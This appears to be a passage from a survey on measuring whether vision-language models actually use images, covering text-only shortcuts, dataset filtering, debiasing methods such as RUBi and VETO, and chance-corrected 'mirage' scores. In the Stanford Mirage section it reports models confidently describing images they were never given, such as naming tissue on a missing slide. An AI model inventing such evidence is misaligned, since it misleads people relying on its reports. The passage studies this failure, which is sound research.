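One remedy is to train the judge on the dataset's text before filtering. Brown and colleagues' Test-Set Stress-Test does this to audit benchmarks. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on part of a dataset and removes the examples in the rest that they predict most reliably. It can remove examples with biases that nobody had identified. In the made-up set, a trained judge would find the phrase, but the filter would discard about 80% of the data. Rewriting the options would fix the same problem and keep the questions.

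Even a trained classifier detects only the cues it can learn. SWAG, a text dataset from 2018, asks which of four sentences comes next after a video caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the developers trained a group of simple classifiers to spot them, then replaced those that were too easy to recognise. The best models of the time scored below 60%, but BERT, a stronger language model released soon afterwards, reached 86.7% after fine-tuning.

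In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%, where chance is 25%. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%. BERT had learned to distinguish the style of human-written endings from that of machine-written ones, which the earlier classifiers had failed to do.

Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT. Its accuracy stayed at about 75% no matter how many of the original language model's endings they replaced, but fell below 30% when the endings came from a better language model, GPT. Filtering with a strong model was therefore not enough when a weak model generated the wrong options.

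Some cues can't be detected from the text alone, however strong the judge is. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides how a second sentence relates to a first. Their model scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the first, although one noun is rarely enough to tell a person the answer. A vision-language model could similarly combine a question's wording with one easily recognised object and ignore the rest of the picture. A text-only filter would keep such questions because they can't be answered without the image.

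### RUBi and Learned-Mixin+H

Developers can also keep the data unchanged and reduce what a model learns from text-solvable examples. Two methods from 2019 do this with a second model that is given only the question.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, attach a question-only network to the main model during training. If $s(x,q)$ is the main model's list of scores for the possible answers and $u(q)$ is the question-only network's output, the training loss uses the adjusted scores

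$$\tilde{s}(x,q) = s(x,q) \odot \sigma(u(q))$$

where $\sigma$ turns each output into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists answer by answer. The question-only network also has its own loss, which trains it to predict the answer. After training, the developers remove it and use the main model's original scores.

In Cadene and colleagues' example, which also uses bananas, the question-only network favours "yellow". When the banana is yellow, this raises the adjusted probability of that answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns less from the example. When the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model learns more.

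Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the question-only model first. They then combine its probabilities $b$ with the main model's probabilities $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's internal representation of the example and $w$ is a learned list of weights. Through the function $g$, the main model sets how much the question-only model's prediction counts on each example. Training minimises the loss on the combined prediction, but testing uses only $p$.

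In the made-up banana set, suppose $g$ is 1, the question-only model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, and the main model is undecided. The combined prediction is also 0.9 and 0.1, which matches how common the two colours are, so training's pushes towards the two answers cancel out. Preferring "yellow" would not reduce the loss, so the main model can reduce it only by using the photographs.

The method can fail if the main model sets $g$ to zero and learns the prior itself. The version called Learned-Mixin+H therefore adds a penalty to the loss,

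$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy. The penalty is largest when $g$ is zero, because the question-only part is then spread evenly over the answers.

Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CP, where the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. RUBi raised it from 38.5% to 47.1%. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary model scored 39.2%, Learned-Mixin 48.7% and Learned-Mixin+H 52.1%.

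These scores don't necessarily reflect better use of the images. In VQA-CP, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, so a model can score well by avoiding them. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that a program choosing answers at random could beat the best published methods on some types of question. RUBi's results fit this finding. Its accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on questions with numbers for answers, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. The 2020 paper also criticises the widespread practice of choosing settings on the test set, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge doing for Learned-Mixin+H.

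Discounting a prior also lowers accuracy when the prior is valid. Given a blurred photograph, the main model in the banana example would treat yellow and green as equally likely, although yellow is nine times as common. Clark and colleagues found that their methods usually lowered accuracy on test data that resembled the training data.

The penalties on text-only learning that Chen and Li tested need no question-only model. For DPO, the penalty is

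$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)}{p(a \mid q)}\right)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training. On MMHal, this penalty reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers that contained a hallucination from 54% to 43%.

### How VETO restricts the update

Shin and colleagues' method, VETO (Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection), prevents fine-tuning from changing how the model responds to the patterns of internal activity that text produces on its own. It leaves the loss unchanged.

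The first step is to record those patterns. The researchers set aside 400 training questions, spread across the 16 families, and ran them through the base model without the videos or the answers. At each layer that fine-tuning would adjust, they collected the incoming activations, which are lists of numbers representing the text at that point. Placing the $n$ lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$, they calculated

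$$C = \frac{1}{n} H H^{\top}$$

The second step is to find the main directions in these activations. The eigenvectors of $C$ are directions, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ measure how much of the activity lies along each one. VETO keeps the smallest number $r$ of directions that together account for a share $\rho$ of the total:

$$\sum_{j \leq r} \lambda_j \geq \rho \sum_j \lambda_j$$

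With $\rho$ at 0.95, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about 250 of 3,584 directions, so text occupies a small part of the available space and leaves the rest free for learning.

The third step takes place during fine-tuning. LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix $W$ as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. After each training step, VETO removes the part of $A$ that responds to the text directions:

$$A \leftarrow A\,(I - U U^{\top})$$

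The columns of $U$ are the saved directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. For any input $z$ made up only of those directions, $Az$ is now zero, so the fine-tuned layer gives exactly the same output as the original one.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the second is always zero without the video. If one row of $A$ is $(0.6, 0.3)$, a text-only activation of $(2, 0)$ produces 1.2, so fine-tuning has changed the response to text. The projection turns the row into $(0, 0.3)$. The text-only activation now produces zero, but an activation of $(2, 1)$, with the video present, produces 0.3, so the model can still learn from what the video adds.

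In the real model, the separation is less complete. With the video present, about 88% of the activity at the word positions still lies along the text directions, compared with 95% without it. VETO learns mainly from the remaining 12%, which was enough to learn the SSv2 task.

### VETO compared with other remedies

The table compares methods for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the filtered SSv2 questions. The last column is the rise in text-only accuracy over the base model's 19.3%.

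| Method | What it changes | Accuracy with video | Text-only gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 89.6% | +30.5 |
| Reshuffled options | Order of the options in each pass | 89.4% | +30.2 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | Loss | 83.4% | +13.3 |
| mDPO | Loss | 87.0% | +26.1 |
| Random directions removed | Update | 89.6% | +30.4 |
| VETO | Update | 89.2% | +6.0 |

VETO lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and removed four fifths of the text-only gain. Text-only accuracy with VETO was 25.3%, about chance, so almost no measurable shortcut remained on this test. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, which is good evidence that VETO's effect depends on the specific directions found from the text. The other six video models also kept nearly all of their accuracy gain under VETO.

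The timing of the projection made a large difference. Projecting once before training left a text-only gain of 30.0 points, because later training steps moved the model back into the text directions. Projecting once after training reduced the gain to 2.4 points, but accuracy fell to 82.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently stored some useful learning along those directions, and a model trained with VETO from the start learned not to rely on it.

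The comparison is less fair to the two methods that change the loss. Each was run only once, while the other results are averages over three runs. For Learned-Mixin+H, Shin and colleagues reused the penalty weight that Clark and colleagues had chosen for VQA-CP. Shin and colleagues' appendix gives the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would encourage the model to ignore the question-only model. This may be a misprint, but if they trained with that formula, the result understates how well the method works. mDPO's objective, which compares intact and damaged images, was designed to reduce hallucination in open-ended answers. The comparison omits Chen and Li's penalty, the closest alternative to VETO among methods that change the loss.

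VETO adds only about 6% to the compute needed for one pass through the data. Learned-Mixin+H used five times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, mostly because it required training the question-only model first.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

Shin and colleagues tested the same models on six benchmarks that they hadn't used for training. They filtered each one with the base model first.

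| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | VETO accuracy | Text-only gain, fine-tuned | Text-only gain, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% | +17.0 | +4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% | 66.9% | +13.5 | +7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | +10.9 | +5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% | +7.8 | +3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | +7.6 | +3.0 |
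| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% | +4.0 | +2.4 |

VETO scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all six, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. This is the study's best evidence that the shortcut does harm, because both models trained on the same questions and differed only in the projection. Removing random directions instead resulted in a score of 62.1% on Perception Test, closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to VETO.

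The harm was modest, though, and a model that learns a shortcut can still get better at using videos. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat the base model on four of the six benchmarks, with the largest gain, 11.8 points, on AoTBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a video is playing forward or backward. It brought no improvement on the other two, one of which was Perception Test.

These tests can't measure how much VETO hurts performance on questions where text is legitimately useful, because the filter removed the questions that the base model could reliably answer from their wording. The projection blocks every new use of the text directions, including valid ones. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical videos might need to learn which instruments surgeons use for a particular operation, and VETO could make that harder.

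The size of the shortcut also depends on the training data. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two other datasets, NExT-QA and STAR, whose questions and options they describe as freely written. Ordinary fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy by 8.1 points on NExT-QA and 11.6 on STAR, compared with 30.5 on SSv2. VETO raised it by 1.3 points on both NExT-QA and STAR, and accuracy with the video was about the same for the two methods. SSv2's templates and padded options therefore probably make it an extreme case, but shortcuts also formed without them.

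All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions about videos. A model that writes its own answers can't learn cues from the wording of the options, but it can still learn which answers are common. The researchers also note that the shortcut can't be measured as directly in open-ended answers.

### Reconciling the result with VidGround

In VidGround, a training run by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on filtered data outperformed one trained on the full data. This seems to conflict with the finding that filtering doesn't prevent shortcuts, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

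| | VidGround | Fine-tuning by Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Judge | GPT-5-mini, one attempt | The base model itself, three attempts |
| Training questions | Varied questions about videos and images | Templated questions about actions |
| Main measure | Accuracy with the video | Accuracy with and without the video |

The last difference matters most. Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include text-only accuracy after training, so VidGround may have learned shortcuts that don't show up in its scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered SSv2 questions raised accuracy with the video by 40.5 points, so it would also look like a great success if that were the only measure.

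Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence of grounding. They compared the models' written reasoning on several VideoMMMU questions and found that VidGround referred to the videos' content, while the model trained on the full data relied more on general knowledge and elimination. But these were selected examples, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

The differences in data and training could also mean that VidGround learned fewer shortcuts. Its questions came from many sources, so a cue in one source's wording would help with only some of them. GRPO may be slower to pick up such cues because it can reinforce only answers that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the correct answer every time. But GRPO rewards a correct guess based on the words "The person" as much as a correct answer based on the video. VidGround's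 short training run doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since 1,000 questions were enough for one to form on SSv2.

Both results can be true if filtering improves the training data without removing everything a model can learn from the text. Shin and colleagues used only filtered data in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether the shortcut would have been larger without the filter. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that filtering can raise accuracy, though their two models also differed in training procedure. Testing VidGround and its starting model on new questions without the videos would show whether VidGround's text-only accuracy had also risen.

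## Measuring grounding by removing the image

Testing VidGround and its starting model, each with and without the videos, would give four accuracies. Researchers combine such numbers in several ways, and different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about how much a model depends on the image.

### Differences, ratios and chance

Let $V$ be a model's accuracy with the images, $T$ its text-only accuracy and $c$ the accuracy expected from random guessing. The main measures are

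$$\text{visual gain} = V - T, \qquad \text{mirage score} = \frac{T}{V}, \qquad \text{corrected mirage score} = \frac{T - c}{V - c}$$

In a 2026 Stanford study, Asadi and colleagues introduced the mirage score, the fraction of a model's accuracy that remains without the images. The chance-corrected version is the fraction of the model's margin over chance that remains. Correcting both accuracies for lucky guesses and then taking their ratio gives the same formula, because the factor $1 - c$, where $c$ is chance accuracy, cancels.

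On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without the images, which is 47.9%. With the images, it scored 76.0%. The visual gain is 28.1 points, and the two scores are

$$\frac{0.479}{0.760} \approx 0.63, \qquad \frac{0.479 - 0.25}{0.760 - 0.25} \approx 0.45$$

So the model keeps almost two thirds of its accuracy without the images, but less than half of its margin over chance.

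The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. In the made-up set of questions about which cup is fuller, accuracy was 50% with text only and 95% with the photographs. The raw mirage score is 0.53, even though the text contains no clues to the answer, and the corrected score is zero. On yes/no questions, even a model with perfect vision has a raw score of about 0.5 when the text contains no clues.

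Correcting for chance can also reverse a comparison between benchmarks. Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system has raw scores of 0.82 on BLINK and 0.74 on MMMU-Pro, which suggest that BLINK needs the images less. The corrected scores are about zero on BLINK and 0.67 on MMMU-Pro, which suggest the opposite.

The visual gain has a different weakness. It can't exceed 100 points minus the text-only accuracy. A model with perfect vision gains at most 10 points on the banana questions, because guessing "yellow" already gets 90% of them right. The gain can also rise while a model is learning a shortcut. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on templated video questions, both its visual gain and its text-only accuracy rose.

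All these measures are averages, which hide what happens on single questions. If $b$ is the share of questions that a model gets right only with the image, and $d$ the share it gets right only without it, then

$$V - T = b - d$$

A 5-point gain from adding the images could mean that 5% of the answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, or that 25% changed from wrong to right and 20% from right to wrong.

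A model that answers a question correctly both with and without the image may still have used the image when it was available, so a mirage score of 0.63 doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 ignored the image in 63% of its correct answers.

### The Stanford Mirage study

Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a response that confidently describes an image the model never received. To count mirages, they wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and attached no images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide.

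Overall, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images, but the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions in this evaluation, so random guessing accounts for a large part of its score.

The exact counts are available for three models on three of the benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions, and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. Both give five answer options per question. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

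| Benchmark | Model | Text-only accuracy | Accuracy with images | Visual gain | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
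| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The measures also give conflicting results for MMMU-Pro and MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 has higher text-only accuracy on MMMU-Pro, which suggests that its questions depend less on the images, but a lower mirage score, which suggests the opposite.

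Asadi and colleagues report that text-only accuracy was larger than the visual gain for every model on every benchmark or, equivalently, that every mirage score was above 0.5. This is inconsistent with the counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, although those counts may come from a separate run.

The models may also have memorised some of the answers, which would let them answer without the image even when the question contains no hint. All six benchmarks are public, and the prompts named the dataset the questions came from. In a separate test, adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's text-only accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

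### Scores from newer models

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, both released in 2026. Each question came with one correct and one wrong answer, so random guessing would score 50% on average. In the test without images, models that accept text alone received only the question and the two options, while the others also received a plain grey picture.

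| Model | Accuracy with image | Text-only accuracy | Visual gain | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 93.5% | 55.2% | 38.3 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% | 34.1 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.0% | 59.6% | 27.4 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.9% | 51.4% | 17.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 57.3% | 48.6% | 8.7 | 0.85 | −0.19 |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.1 have almost the same raw mirage score, but GPT-6-Luna's corrected score is only a quarter of GPT-5.1's. CLIP-B/16, an older model that matches pictures with captions, has the highest raw score in the table because it does little better than chance even with the image. Its corrected score isn't informative either, since the formula divides by a margin of only 7.3 points.

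None of the 20 models scored above 60% without the images. The best was GPT-4.1, which is older than the two Google and OpenAI models at the top of the table. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Winoground, one of the ten benchmarks, uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, so general knowledge doesn't help much in choosing between them. Kang and colleagues also counted any reply that wasn't a single option letter as wrong, so refusals would lower the text-only scores.

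The visual gain can vary widely with the questions. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on ten kinds of material, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, and found a gain of 1.2 points on one kind and 77.3 on another. Part of that difference probably comes from question format, because about two fifths of the questions were open-ended and hard to guess. The test also didn't control for refusals, and a limit on output length cut off some long answers.

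In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, six open models answered 40–69% of the benchmark's basic questions correctly with the images and only 5–9% without them. Each model's mirage score was therefore at most about 0.23.

### Answering as if the image were there

The wording of the prompt can change text-only accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images, they normally left the prompt as it was, so it still referred to a picture. In another test, they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, and its accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the unchanged prompt in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

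They suggest that a model draws on patterns in the dataset when it answers as if it had an image, and answers more conservatively when told to guess. If so, a filter that tells its judge to guess would miss some text-solvable questions. But the test covered only one model, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers.

Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern on VideoMME. It had often refused to answer, so it scored much higher when Zhang and colleagues told it to guess. The effect of the instruction therefore depends on what a model does by default. It is safer to run both prompts and treat the higher score as the model's text-only accuracy.

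Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages come from two processes. In one, the model answers directly from cues in the text. In the other, the question leads it to form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and it answers from that. If they are right, removing text cues from a dataset would address only the first process.

To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a$ after the real question $q$ with its probability after an empty one, $q_0$, such as "What is the answer?":

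$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a \mid q_0)$$

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) measures how much the question changes the likelihood of the correct answer. It complements visual information gain, which measures what the image adds once the model has the question. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. This means the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, which indicate what form the answer should take.

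Ben-Levi and colleagues counted a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. The models produced many such responses on VQA-RAD, although the text seemed to give them little help. The researchers hypothesize that the models imagined the missing images. But a model that used the image properly would also meet the criterion for a mirage-like response if it guessed the right answer from the text alone.

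### The text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of its public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the fine-tuned model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

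The question-only network of 2015 beat people who couldn't see DAQUAR's photographs, but this model beat specialists who had the X-rays. The result shows that a model trained on ReXVQA can score very well without learning anything about X-rays. It isn't evidence that radiologists interpret X-rays poorly, because the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn how the questions were constructed.

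### B-Clean and the questions it leaves

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for comparing models on questions that need the images. It tests every model in the comparison without the images, removes each question that any of them answers correctly, then tests the models with the images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, then also removes the questions that model can answer. The results below don't include this step.

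| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently, it would remove about half of a set of five-option questions. On MicroVQA, the models' correct answers look almost independent of each other. Given the models' text-only accuracies, full independence would leave 21% of the questions, and B-Clean left 23%. If the wording had given away the answers to one fixed set of questions, the models would mostly have answered the same ones correctly, and more questions would have remained.

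Like other text-only filters, B-Clean tends to keep questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, so the remaining questions aren't a fair sample of those that need the images. This is probably why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The shortfall is only about 11 questions and could be bad luck, but all three models' scores fell to around chance after filtering, from an average of about 65%.

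Suppose a model repeats its text-only answer on a share $r$ of the remaining questions and gets the others right with probability $v$. All the repeated answers are wrong, because B-Clean kept only questions that the model had failed, so its accuracy is

$$(1 - r)\,v$$

With $r$ at 0.7 and $v$ at 0.5, this is 15%. On the full benchmark, a model that repeats its text-only answer would often be correct. B-Clean keeps only the questions where that answer is wrong, so it penalises a model for relying on its priors, even sound ones.

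The visual gain also isn't meaningful on the cleaned questions, because each compared model's text-only accuracy on them is zero by construction. GPT-5.1's gain on MMMU-Pro rises from 28.1 to 67.1 points with cleaning, although the model hasn't changed.

Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, and suggest that answers found without the images had inflated some of the original scores. Both changes were swaps between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which finished one or two points apart, a difference that could easily be sampling error. GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro did disappear, but better guessing from the text doesn't explain that lead, since GPT-5.1's text-only accuracy was slightly lower than Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

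They recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. A new model would have an advantage, because the filter hasn't removed the questions it can guess.

### The Test-Set Stress-Test

B-Clean's optional step is similar to the Test-Set Stress-Test, which Brown and colleagues published in November 2025. They argue that benchmark designers should train a model on the text of their own test to measure how much of it the model can answer without the images. The test uses cross-validation, in which a language model trains on the text of four fifths of the benchmark and then answers the remaining fifth, and this is repeated for each fifth.

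A question's bias score, $s(x)$, is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The model never trained on that question, so a high score means that patterns elsewhere in the test, or the model's general knowledge, were enough to predict the answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the procedure gave these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Built from templates | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
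|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | No | 35.3% | 41.7% | +6.4 |
| MMMU | No | 34.9% | 43.5% | +8.6 |
| VSI-Bench | Yes | 25.0% | 56.4% | +31.4 |
| CV-Bench | Yes | 40.1% | 73.4% | +33.3 |

The two benchmarks built from templates changed most. For example, some VSI-Bench questions ask for the order in which objects appear in a video, and a clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include it. An untrained judge can't infer this pattern from general knowledge, but a model can learn it from the other questions. Training on the test itself also captures quirks of that set of questions, which a judge trained on separate data from the same source might miss.

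The trained score measures what a model could learn from the test, not what an ordinary model would score. A model that has never trained on similar questions may know none of what the test can teach. Part of the improvement may also come from simple habits, such as always giving the most common answer, which scores 34.0% on VSI-Bench and 43.1% on CV-Bench.

The patterns that a fine-tuned language model has learned can't be read directly from the model, so Brown and colleagues also used random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, with hand-chosen features. The forests scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly more than the language model, and 43.5% on VSI-Bench. On questions about the size of an object, almost all the predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object. A model can memorise the size of the dishwashers in VSI-Bench, which average 90 centimetres with a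 standard deviation of only 3, but it has to measure the ceiling lights, which average 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores to clean a benchmark step by step. They remove a small batch of the most predictable questions, retrain the judge on the rest and recalculate the scores. They stop when the highest score falls below a threshold or they have removed a set number of questions.

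Retraining matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining examples. If a filter left only the green bananas in the made-up set, a retrained judge would learn to answer "green", and those questions would get high scores. B-Clean has no such check unless researchers add its optional step.

On VSI-Bench, this pruning removed 937 of 3,056 questions, including 37% of the counting questions. The table shows how it changed LLaVA-Video-7B's scores before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 questions made from the same templates.

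| Benchmark version | Model | Accuracy with video | Text-only accuracy | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Pruned | Before fine-tuning | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Pruned | Fine-tuned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 |

Pruning barely changed the visual gain before fine-tuning but raised it by about four points afterwards. Fine-tuning still increased text-only accuracy on the pruned version by 11.7 points, so useful cues must have remained. One likely reason is that the pruning relied on the random forests, which had detected far fewer of VSI-Bench's cues than the language model had.

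### Why a failed text-only test doesn't clear a dataset

A dataset may contain shortcuts even if a trained judge finds none. Feng and colleagues made this argument in 2019 about partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested on only part of each input, such as the question. If such a model scores well, the dataset has a problem, but if it fails, researchers have ruled out only the patterns that this model could learn from that part of the input.

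They demonstrated this by altering SNLI, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different answer and replaced its first sentence with that answer. A model that receives only the second sentence gets the same input three times with three different answers, so it can't beat chance. A model that receives both sentences can copy the answer from the first.

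Testing a model on the first sentence alone would expose that trick. In another version, they hid the answer from both single-sentence tests by adding one code word to each sentence:

| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| First sentence has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| First sentence has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

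Each code word appears with all three answers, so neither word alone helps predict the answer. The two words together determine it, so a model can answer every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

The original SNLI has weaker patterns of the same kind, which is why the last noun of the first sentence helped a model that was otherwise given only the second sentence. Adding the noun corrected 15% of the model's earlier errors. In one of these examples, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence said that a young boy was crying. The model correctly chose "contradicts", probably because children near cameras in the training examples were often smiling.

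The same reasoning applies to the low text-only scores in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* The scores show that six models couldn't answer the questions from the text alone without further fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on similar questions might do better.

A made-up set of photographs shows how badly image removal can mislead. Half the photographs have a date stamp in the corner. Half the questions begin with "Is" and the rest with "Does". The answer is "yes" if a stamp goes with "Is" or a missing stamp goes with "Does", and "no" otherwise. Without the photographs, a model can only guess and scores 50%. With them, it can score 100% by checking for the stamp. Its visual gain is 50 points and its corrected mirage score is zero, the best results possible on yes/no questions, although it ignores everything else in the picture. Erasing only the stamps would expose the shortcut.

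## Measuring grounding by changing or contradicting the image

Removing the image can't show which part of it a model uses. A model asked how many legs the animal in a picture has may need the picture to recognise a peacock but then answer "two" from memory, even if someone has edited the picture to add a third leg. Its visual gain would still be large. To detect this habit, researchers show the model an image that contradicts what it expects or what the text says.

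### VQA-CP and reversed answer frequencies

One way to measure grounding is to make different answers common in training and in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) does this by redistributing the questions in the two VQA datasets. It groups questions that begin with the same words and have the same answer, then puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In the first version of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, although both sets contain the same kind of photographs.

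The table compares accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 split and on its VQA-CP version.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Text-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Deeper network with images | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Network with attention (SAN) | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| 2016 challenge winner (MCB) | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Every network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The deeper network's lead over the text-only one shrank from 8.6 points to 3.8, so even with the photographs its answers largely followed the training frequencies. On yes/no questions, MCB scored 41.0%, which is below chance. But a network that reasonably combined learned expectations with evidence from a blurry photograph would also lose accuracy when the frequencies reversed, so not all of the drop is evidence of ignoring the image.

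Scores on VQA-CP rose over the next two years, but researchers knew how the split was built when they designed their methods, and a method could score higher simply by avoiding common training answers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports that a random program favouring answers that were rare in training scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, 49.3% on questions with numbers for answers, and 0.02% on all other questions.

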